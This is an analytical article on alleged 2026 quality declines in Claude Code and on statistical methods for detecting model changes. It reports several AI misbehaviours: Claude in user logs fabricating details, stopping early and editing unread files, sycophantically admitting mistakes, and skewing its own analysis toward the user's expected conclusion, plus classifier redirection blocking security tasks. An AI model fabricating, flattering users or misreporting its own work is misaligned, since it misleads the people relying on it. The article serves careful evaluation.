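A later alarm combined these problems. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reported that Claude Code had dropped from a baseline of about 65% with Opus 4.7 to about 52%, "past noise". The 52% was a single day's score. If that day had 50 runs, as MarginLab's did, the 13-point drop gives a z of about 1.9 even if the baseline is exact, and 95 days of checking would produce two or three scores this low by chance. Brown also warns readers not to trust a single bad day. Brown sells a service that lets customers switch between models.

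The same data show the change of model much more clearly. Brown's baseline for Opus 4.6 was about 54%, so the score rose by 11 points with Opus 4.7. Each baseline is the median of 14 daily scores, which would mean about 700 runs, and an 11-point gap between two samples of that size is very unlikely to be chance. A small daily test can detect a large change that lasts for weeks, but it is poor at detecting a small change or a large one that lasts for two days.

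Even a reliable drop wouldn't have shown that Anthropic was secretly serving a cheaper model, as some people in the January discussion believed. A commenter called antirez argued that if Anthropic switched users to Sonnet 4.5 at busy times, the score should fall sharply to Sonnet's level and then recover, but the actual score drifted up and down. Running Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks would have been an easy way to check, but the tracker didn't include that comparison.

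### Six tasks against thirty

On 12 April 2026, a much weaker comparison spread far more widely. BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench coding benchmarks, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. According to VentureBeat, the model's accuracy on BridgeBench's hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth.

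The two runs used different tests, the first with six tasks and the second with 30. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes a reply by the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who called the claim "incredibly bad science". On the six tasks that both runs included, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and Calcraft attributed most of that change to a single fabrication. BridgeMind didn't repeat the tasks, so there was no way to tell whether Claude would usually make that mistake. A community note on the post also pointed out the difference in the number of tasks.

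The 87.6% and the 83.3% are both scores for the same six tasks in the same run, so they must be different measures. Calcraft's figures therefore can't be subtracted directly from BridgeMind's. But the six shared tasks made up only a fifth of the second run, so a two-point drop on them lowers the total by less than half a point. Nearly all of the 15-point drop came from the 24 new tasks. Claude must have averaged roughly 65% on those, and nobody knew how it would have done on them a week earlier.

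Six tasks would have been too few even if BridgeMind had used the same ones both times. If each task is scored pass or fail, a score of 83.3% on six tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the reported decline. The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, but any method would give an imprecise estimate.

Claude Code's harness did have real faults that spring, as Willison (2026) noted later that month, but BridgeMind's post wasn't evidence of them.

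### Code that passes the tests

Even if MarginLab had run enough tasks to measure the pass rate exactly, a pass would mean only that the agent's code satisfied a set of automatic tests, and those tests can be wrong.

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark behind the tracker, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tests reject correct solutions because the tests require details the request never mentioned, while others accept incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

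Broken tasks make a tracker less sensitive. If 15 of the 50 tasks rejected every correct solution, a ten-point loss on the other 35 would lower the overall score by only seven points. Broken tasks don't necessarily cause false alarms, because a task that fails every day adds no variation. MarginLab selected its own subset, so its share of broken tasks may be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate for the whole benchmark.

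A programmer may not want a piece of code even if it is correct. In March 2026, the research group METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes while attempting tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

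Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%, which turned an approval rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

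Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also had to judge old issues without their usual automatic checks.

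A regression tracker that only counts passed tests can miss changes in how many solutions a maintainer would accept. METR found that moving from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while the number of changes that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63. An update could also lower code quality without changing the test score. For example, an agent might pass the tests on 58 out of 100 tasks, with a maintainer willing to accept 29 of those solutions. If an update made its code messier, it might still pass 58 while the maintainer accepted only 22. A programmer would lose about a quarter of the usable results, but the tracker would show no change.

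Newer benchmarks try to measure this directly. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects for the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* and defined what solutions they would accept. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that the benchmark's grading wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro's does. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so a daily tracker built this way would have to use few tasks or spend heavily on new ones.

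## Claude Code in spring 2026: user logs against a steady benchmark

In early April 2026, heavy users of Claude Code published statistics showing a severe decline, but MarginLab's daily tracker showed none. The tracker gave Claude Code short coding tasks in new sessions, whereas the statistics came from two months of real work, much of it in long sessions.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the analysis as a GitHub issue on 2 April. It covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she concluded Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

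Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), so she didn't need Anthropic's help to get the data. The programmer Ben Vanik posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He wrote that Claude had produced it from his data, so the evidence seems to describe mainly one person's work on systems software such as GPU drivers.

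### What the logs recorded

The main measure was how many files Claude read per edit. An agent that edits code without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
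| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code used to save that text in the transcript, but it gradually stopped doing so between 5 and 12 March. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of characters. In 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The published figures imply that the analysis estimated the length of the reasoning by dividing the signature's length by about 2.65, so a signature of 1,560 characters would indicate about 589 characters of reasoning.

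| Period in 2026 | Estimated median reasoning per block | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters | – |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| 1–5 March | 560 characters | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | −73% |

If Anthropic changed the signatures when it hid the text, the estimate would be unreliable, but only for the March figures. The 67% fall happened in February, when the text was still visible and anyone with the logs could have measured it directly.

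The analysis estimates that Claude reasoned slightly more after its reasoning text was hidden than in the days just before. That estimate doesn't support the analysis's opening claim, which links the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his reply to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display, and had made Claude Code faster because the system no longer had to summarise the reasoning for users. He suggested that Claude's analysis of the transcripts might have treated hidden reasoning as missing.

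That suggests the visible text had been a summary, though it doesn't explain the fall in February. Outsiders don't know whether a signature's length depends on the summary or on the full reasoning.

Cherny accepted that two other changes could have reduced the reasoning. Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking when Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, so the model decided how long to reason at each step instead of having a fixed budget. Anthropic then lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 3 March (4 March in its later account). Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain reduced reasoning in February.

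Adaptive thinking could lower the median reasoning length a lot without affecting difficult work. Suppose Claude used to write 2,200 characters of reasoning at each of ten steps. If it now writes 700 at the six easy steps and still writes 2,200 at the four hard ones, the median falls by 68%. The analysis didn't separate easy steps from hard ones, so it can't show whether this happened.

Laurenzo replied that her team had already been using the maximum effort setting and that it hadn't helped, which suggests that the lower default wasn't the cause. The default could still have applied in some sessions, though, because users had to choose maximum effort again in each conversation unless they set it through a configuration variable. One commenter also said that the setting didn't apply to subagents, the helper agents that a session can start. Subagents made 26% of Vanik's requests in March,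 so the lower default may have affected part of his work.

A few hours later, Cherny conceded more in a second reply. He had read five transcripts from another user and confirmed that every request had used high effort. He wrote that Claude had done no reasoning at the steps where it made up details, such as a version number, and that its answers were correct at the steps with deep reasoning. He thought adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some steps.

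The user chose those transcripts because the sessions had gone wrong, so they can't show how often Claude skips its reasoning and still answers correctly. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting poor answers. Vanik, apparently posting as "noxa", said he had already turned it off but didn't say when.

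MarginLab's tracker seemed to support Anthropic. On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal", meaning it had detected no significant decline.

### Had Claude changed, or the work?

Vanik's "good" baseline period covers only two weeks because Claude had deleted his January logs, which contained much of his work. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so at least the first days of the baseline must come from an earlier model. For a user who switched from that model to Opus 4.6, the weights had changed too.

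The amount of work in the logs also rose sharply. Claude made about 80 edits a day in the good period, 620 in the next and 930 in the last, calculated from the analysis's figures for edits to unread files and their share of all edits. Only about 7% of the tool calls came from the good period. In early March, Vanik went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects.

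Some kinds of work need more reading than others, so the average number of files read per edit depends on the mix of work. Suppose Claude reads ten files per edit when investigating an unfamiliar problem and one when making routine changes. If half the edits belong to investigations, the average is 5.5 files per edit. If that share drops to a tenth, the average drops to 1.9. This drop is nearly as large as the reported one, even though Claude handles each kind of work the same way as before.

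Growth in March can't explain why the ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. But the February logs are probably also incomplete. They contain 5,608 prompts from Vanik but only 1,498 requests to the model, though each prompt must produce at least one request. The weekly figures for February may therefore rest on a small, unrepresentative part of his work.

The interruptions are better evidence that something had gone wrong for him. By the end of March he was stopping Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, more than 12 times as often as in the good period. A user who has lost confidence in an agent will interrupt it sooner, which could account for part of the rise. But he was trying to supervise many agents at once, so he had good reason to let them run. Judging from the logs, his results very likely got worse, but we can't tell how much of that was due to Claude Code.

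### The three changes Anthropic confirmed

In its explanation of 23 April, Anthropic gave the dates of the three changes and the models they affected.

| Change | Dates | Models | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Four weeks |
| Reasoning deleted in sessions that had been idle | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | One week |
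| Limit on answer length | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | None |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside Claude Code, but one commenter noticed only after output quality "nosedived", and estimated having lost about a day's work. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

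Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April. According to VentureBeat, the changelog entry for that day lists business and API customers but not individual subscribers, so some users may have stayed on medium longer.

Anthropic added the limit on answer length when it released Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The instruction lowered scores on one of these by 3%. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it made, but the score fell by the same amount for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

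### How Claude lost its reasons

Deleting reasoning began as a way to save money and time. The servers keep a cache, a temporary copy of the conversation they have already processed, so that they only have to process the newest message. The cache expires after an hour without activity. Cherny told 6keZbCECT2uB, a Hacker News user who often left sessions idle for hours or days, that when someone resumed such a session, the servers had to process the whole conversation again, up to 900,000 tokens in an extreme case. This used up a large part of the user's allowance.

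Anthropic decided that when someone resumed such a session, the harness should delete Claude's older reasoning once, to shorten the conversation, and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, the harness deleted older reasoning at every later turn too.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a login test, and Claude writes one block of reasoning per turn. In block A, it finds that a time-zone error makes the test fail. In block B, it rules out the database as the cause. In block C, it decides to correct the time inside the login code, because changing the shared clock would break the billing system. The programmer then takes a 70-minute lunch break.

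| Turn | Earlier reasoning Claude should have received | Earlier reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| 3, before lunch | A, B | A, B |
| 4, after lunch | C | C |
| 5 | C, D | D |
| 6 | C, D, E | E |
| 7 | C, D, E, F | F |

At turn 4, everything still works as Anthropic intended. Blocks A and B are gone, but Claude's context still includes its reason for leaving the shared clock alone. At turn 5, block C is gone too. The context still contains the programmer's messages and Claude's edits, but not the reasons for the edits. If the programmer now reports the same error on another page, Claude may well suggest changing the shared clock.

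If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness treated it as a new turn and deleted Claude's reasoning about the task in progress. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the servers couldn't reuse their copy of it. Anthropic thinks this is why some users ran out of their allowance so quickly. Others may have run out because Anthropic tightened the limits at peak hours on the same day it introduced the bug.

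A benchmark like MarginLab's could not have triggered this bug, however many tasks it ran. Each task started with an empty history and ran without a break, so no session was idle for an hour. To detect the bug, a test would have had to let Claude do some work, wait more than an hour, and then make several requests that depended on its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but several commenters on its explanation disagreed. One said it was very common to plan a task with Claude, leave it to work, and not return for over an hour.

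Even a test with a long pause might have missed the bug, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning prevented it in most command-line sessions. This is one reason Anthropic's own engineers had trouble reproducing it. The bug had also passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automatic test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

### Was the tracker sensitive enough?

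The tracker could have detected the other two changes, since both affected new sessions. By 6 April, the lower default effort had been in place for more than a month, so if MarginLab used the default, all of the tracker's latest monthly data would have been collected at the lower effort.

The table shows how often real declines of different sizes would have crossed the tracker's alarm thresholds of 4.8 points for a week and 2.3 points for a month. It assumes that Claude Code normally solved 55% of the tasks and that MarginLab knew that rate exactly.

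| Real fall in the pass rate | Detected in one week (350 runs) | Detected in one month (1,400 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 41% |
| 3 points | 25% | 70% |
| 5 points | 53% | 98% |

The "Nominal" status is therefore good evidence that medium effort didn't lower Claude Code's score on these tasks by five points. It is only weak evidence against a two-point drop, which would fit Anthropic's description of the results as slightly worse. The loss could also have been larger on harder work than on the benchmark. The tracker's count of output tokens would have been a more direct sign of reduced reasoning, but the people who cited the tracker in April mentioned only its status.

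One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have no reason to weaken Claude for a tracker that paid for each token. MarginLab was using an ordinary subscription in January, so this objection probably doesn't apply. The commenter also thought Anthropic could recognise the benchmark and give it better service, but offered no evidence that it did.

The limit on answer length came ten days after the "Nominal" reading, so that reading can't reflect its effect. The limit lasted four days, or about 200 runs. With so few runs, a change would have to reach nearly seven points to be statistically significant, and a real fall of three points would produce a significant result only about 13% of the time. Opus 4.7 also arrived on the day the limit began, and it scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.6 in Brown's tracking data, so a tracker would have shown a large improvement that masked the limit's small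 loss.

A controlled experiment with another coding agent suggests that pass rates are often a poor measure of changes in a harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With only 50 tasks, the researchers could have missed modest changes in the pass rate, as MarginLab could. They found that declines most often followed changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages the conversation's history, which is where Anthropic's bug was.

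### Who was right?

Users who said Claude Code had become worse in March and April were right. Anthropic confirmed three causes, and two of them affected people who had not changed any settings or left a session idle. Anthropic also said users' reports had helped it find the faults.

Anthropic's early statements could easily have led a customer with a forgetful agent to conclude that nothing was wrong with Claude Code. Cherny answered one accusation that the company had secretly weakened the product with "This is false". On 11 April, according to VentureBeat, his colleague Thariq Shihipar said that Anthropic had found no evidence for the strongest claims. The company had released its fix for the reasoning bug the day before. Both men may have been right that Anthropic had not deliberately weakened the product.

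There is no good evidence that the weights got worse. Anthropic says that its API and the servers that run the model were unaffected. That fits the three causes it found, which were all in the harness or its settings, but this is the company's own account. In the discussion of Laurenzo's analysis, one developer who used Claude through a different harness reported the same decline and concluded that the harness wasn't the cause. Another had noticed it in GitHub Copilot. The three confirmed changes can't explain those reports, which may be due to chance, higher expectations or a fault that Anthropic did not find.

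Other figures don't settle the question either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. This is a comparison between two models, and it shows almost no difference. The head of another security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan doesn't explain how. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three confirmed faults was active when BridgeMind announced on 12 April that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed".

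Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had problems, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm her analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates don't match nearly as well. Most of the fall in reading and reasoning happened in February, before any of the three changes. Her team said it used maximum effort, which would have protected it from the first change, at least in its main sessions. The second change overlapped with only the last week of the logs and didn't affect most command-line sessions. The third came after the logs ended.

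Adaptive thinking is a better candidate because it began at the right time and Cherny admitted that it sometimes gave too little reasoning to a step. Anthropic didn't mention that problem in its explanation. The move to Opus 4.6 and the change in Vanik's workload are also possible causes, and the logs can't separate them.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but it has denied deliberately making its models worse to cope. However, two of the three changes were meant to reduce delays or the number of tokens processed. As with the faults of 2025, Anthropic could have been trying to save resources without intending to lower quality.

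*The Claude Code Nerf* goes further and argues that companies with fixed-price subscriptions will inevitably reduce quality without telling users. Its main example is Vanik's March usage, which would have cost $42,121 at API prices but cost him $400. API prices differ from Anthropic's own costs, but the example does show that a few heavy users can be very expensive to serve. It is not evidence that Anthropic secretly lowered quality in response.

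### Claude's account of its own decline

The analysis ends with a first-person note in which Claude describes seeing its own performance fall and asks Anthropic to restore its ability to think. The note is moving, but it adds no evidence of a decline, because Claude had no memory of working for Vanik in February. It had only his logs and his belief that it had declined, and another model given the same material could have written much the same note. Claude also wrote that it could not tell "from the inside" whether it was thinking deeply.

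Models are also unreliable when they explain their own reasoning. A commenter cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints and checked whether the models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time.

The analysis treats Claude's admissions of poor work as further evidence of decline. It calls them unprompted, but all three examples begin with "You're right", so Claude was responding to criticism. Admissions rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tool calls, while interruptions rose from 0.9 to 11.4. Vanik was correcting Claude far more often, and a model that tends to agree with its user will admit more mistakes when the user finds more fault. The admissions are therefore not independent evidence of decline.

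The statistics are more useful, because anyone with the logs can check them, whoever did the calculations. But Claude made several mistakes that favoured Vanik's view:

- It counted 173 occasions after 8 March on which a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. Vanik had built the script in response to that behaviour, so a count of zero from before it existed means nothing. The five categories of incident also add up to only 149.
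- It reported that Vanik's use of the word "simplest" had risen by 642%. Judging by the number of words in his prompts, that was an increase from about four uses to 19.
- It inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times, because the hour with the most reasoning had 8.8 times as much as the hour with the least, up from 2.6 times before the text was hidden. The highest figure came from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is still about 2.6.

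A person could have made the same mistakes, especially one already convinced of the conclusion. But the exact percentages made the analysis look more rigorous than it was, and Om Patel's popular post on X presented the 67% fall in estimated reasoning as a measurement of how much "dumber" Claude had become.

Claude could have given more useful evidence if it hadn't known which answer Vanik expected. He could have removed the dates from sessions on similar tasks, shuffled the sessions, and asked a model to rate each one's quality. If the March sessions had still received lower ratings, that would have supported his view of the decline, whether or not Claude did the rating.

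## How to tell whether a model has changed and whether it is worse

Vanik's logs weren't enough to distinguish a change in Claude Code from a change in his work. A better investigation would test separately whether the system changed and whether it now does the same work less well. Checking for a change is cheap, and hourly tests of an inexpensive model can cost about 50 cents a year. Showing that a coding agent has become slightly worse takes hundreds of realistic tasks and can cost thousands of dollars.

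### Comparing two samples of text

To check for a change, a tester sends the same prompts to a service at two different times, or to the service and a trusted copy of the model. The two sets of replies will differ even if nothing has changed, so the tester needs to measure the difference and work out how large it could be by chance.

A simple statistic can detect a change in a model's output. In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues had five old OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features of the texts such as word count and sentiment. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old texts and 52% of the new ones have at most 200 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, the statistic is 0.12. With 11,000 texts in each sample, chance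 would rarely produce a gap above 0.02.

Word count was the most sensitive feature. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from an older and a newer model in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample, word counts revealed a difference of three percentage points between mixtures in 97% of comparisons, but never a difference of two. The method could therefore detect an update that had reached only a small share of requests, though few users would pay for that many texts.

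Dima and colleagues also told Llama 3 in its system prompt that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", instructed it to ignore that sentence, and had it write 3,000 book reviews. Each review looked normal on its own, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.42 instead of the usual 0.58. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest LLM ever" also lowered the average, to 0.48. A tester could therefore have been certain that the instructions had changed but wrong about what they said.

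An earlier paper, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares the texts themselves. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same character or token. If replies from the same source match at more positions than replies from different sources, the two sources probably differ. To see how large a gap chance can produce, the tester can pool the replies and repeatedly split them at random, as Xu and Wu did with benchmark results. A threshold that only 5% of the random splits exceed keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

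Gao and colleagues tried this on known changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the method's median chance of detecting a change was 77%. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave different output from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

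*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper method, B3IT, which uses only the first token of each reply.

For most prompts at temperature 0, one token is so much more likely than the others that a small change in the weights doesn't affect the output. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and rounding differences decide which one appears. These prompts are extremely sensitive to changes in the model.

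When a model is choosing between two tokens, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is its lead in score and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. If that token had already led by 1, the same update would have left its probability at almost exactly 100%, and no practical number of samples would have revealed the change.

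The test has five steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep five whose replies don't all begin with the same token.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times, and record how often each first token appears. This is the reference.
3. Each day, send each prompt three more times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the new and the reference frequencies, halve the total, and average the results over the five prompts.
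5. Report a change if this average has stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stays above it for as long.

Suppose half the reference replies to one prompt begin with "Hello" and half with "I". If the next three replies begin with "Hello", "Hello" and "I", the distance is (|0.67 − 0.5| + |0.33 − 0.5|) / 2, or about 0.17. If all three begin with "Hello", the distance is 0.5.

If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give three identical tokens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. A daily test with one such prompt and three draws would therefore raise a false alarm about one day in four. Ten draws would cut the rate to 0.2%. Averaging over several prompts also works. The average for five evenly tied prompts can reach 0.5 only if all five give three identical tokens on the same day, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. The chance of this happening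 four days in a row is negligible. Real ties aren't exact, though, and requests that reach the same server together may not be independent, so the actual false alarm rate could be higher.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open-weight models, which they altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. At a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, B3IT rated an altered copy as more different from the original than an unaltered copy about 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative that also used only the output text reached 61% at the same price. B3IT still reached 87% when the only change was one step of fine-tuning on a single example.

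They then monitored 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its changelog, reporting that on 29 January it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different one. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain what happened at the other seven services. The monitored services were also cheap. B3IT can't easily test a service that hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never receives the first token.

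Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the tokens themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these probabilities to monitor 189 services for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" every hour and compared each token's average log probability from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

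When the researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had noticed, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. In September 2025, OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A minimum like this can make this kind of monitoring more expensive, even if the provider doesn't intend it to.

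### Looking for a hidden substitute

Most of the research published in 2026 is about dishonest sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It used the test from Gao and colleagues and another method, and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different output from the official ones on two sets of hard questions. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a reseller as honest, because the result applies only to the sampled questions.

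*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But with only 16 comparisons, a method with a false alarm rate as high as 17% would still raise none about one time in twenty.

For coding agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in given situations. Small changes to a prompt often alter a reply's wording but seldom the choice of tool, so an honest provider that uses different instructions is less likely to trigger a false alarm. The method detected every substitution in 630 pairs of models.

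A dishonest provider might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. This adds individual replies that would be very unusual for the advertised model, whereas an honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt mainly shifts all replies together. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for the unusual replies. It is unclear whether this method would have caught Anthropic's misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025, which also affected only a fraction of traffic, because those requests still went to Claude.

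### A different answer may be a better one

None of these tests measures quality. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of services with the gap in their accuracy on programming tasks. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the gap, but it could not show which service was better. Some pairs were far apart even though both services failed nearly every task, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

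One suspected change, which Together AI's changelog confirmed, replaced a 7-billion-weight model with a newer 14-billion-weight one. Most users may well have received better answers, but anyone who had carefully adjusted their prompts to the old model could have received worse ones. Another suspected change, in a model served by the provider Chutes, was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

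A service can also pass such a test while users get much worse results. A one-token prompt sent to the API bypasses the harness, so B3IT could not have detected any of the three faults that Anthropic confirmed in Claude Code in spring 2026. Finding no change is good evidence only about the weights and the serving stack, and only for the sampled requests.

### Which model replied?

A tester can also mistake one model's answers for another's. When Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers flagged a request, a weaker Claude model answered it. A benchmark that recorded only the requested model's name would have counted the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's.

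Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a set of tasks and the weaker model solves 65%. If Anthropic adjusts its classifiers so that the share of redirected tasks rises from 2% to 22%, the overall score falls from 79.7% to 76.7%, even though neither model has changed. A tester who recorded which model replied to each request can easily find the cause, because the number of redirected tasks has risen sharply.

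Security tasks are especially likely to cause this confusion. In September 2026, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) published coding results for 17 models. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security test report, while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the report. The Rails developers thought Fable 5.1 was less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem. Without a record of which model replied, the failures might equally have come from a classifier that blocked the request or from the weaker model that took over.

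To compare the weights of two versions, the tester should exclude from both sets of results any task that was redirected under either version. Redirected tasks should stay in if the aim is to find out whether users now get worse results, because users receive those answers too. The recorded model name is also reliable only if the company reports it accurately. Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable 5 for some AI research, which no label would have revealed.

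### Designing a test that could settle the matter

Suppose a company releases new weights and a new version of its coding agent in the same week, and users say the agent has become worse. Before running any tests, the tester should write down one main measure, such as the share of tasks on which a programmer would accept the result without changes. The plan should also state the smallest drop that would matter and the number of tasks. Without this plan, the tester can too easily find a decline somewhere, because checking many measures produces false alarms, as does checking one measure every day.

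The tester then needs the old and new versions of each part:

| Set-up | Weights | Harness | Settings | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Old | Old | – |
| B | New | Old | Old | Effect of the new weights |
| C | Old | New | Old | Effect of the new harness |
| D | Old | Old | New | Effect of the new settings |
| E | New | New | New | What users experienced |

Comparing E with A shows whether users lost anything, and the other set-ups help find the cause. The separate effects may not add up to the total, because developers often write a harness with a particular model in mind. New weights might do badly in the old harness and well in the new one.

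A change of harness can easily affect a model's score more than a small change in the weights. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro across three harnesses. Some of that spread may be due to chance, but a tester who let the harness vary between tests could not attribute a three-point drop to the weights.

The tester should run all the setups on the same days and in random order, so that a busy hour or a faulty server affects them equally. Toloka's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 lacked this safeguard. Each record should include the time, the harness version, the settings, the number of tokens and the name of the model that replied.

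The tasks should be a random sample of real work from before the update. Tasks chosen because the new version failed them will give a misleading result. Suppose both versions solve every task 60% of the time. If the old version is given 100 tasks that the new version has just failed, it will solve about 60 of them. This would wrongly suggest a large decline, because the new version would also solve about 60 if it tried again.

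Each set-up should attempt the tasks in both new and long sessions. Some of the long sessions should run until the harness compacts the history, and some should include a break of more than an hour, because Anthropic's reasoning bug appeared only after such a break. The tester should report results for new and long sessions separately, since a gain in new sessions could hide a loss in long ones.

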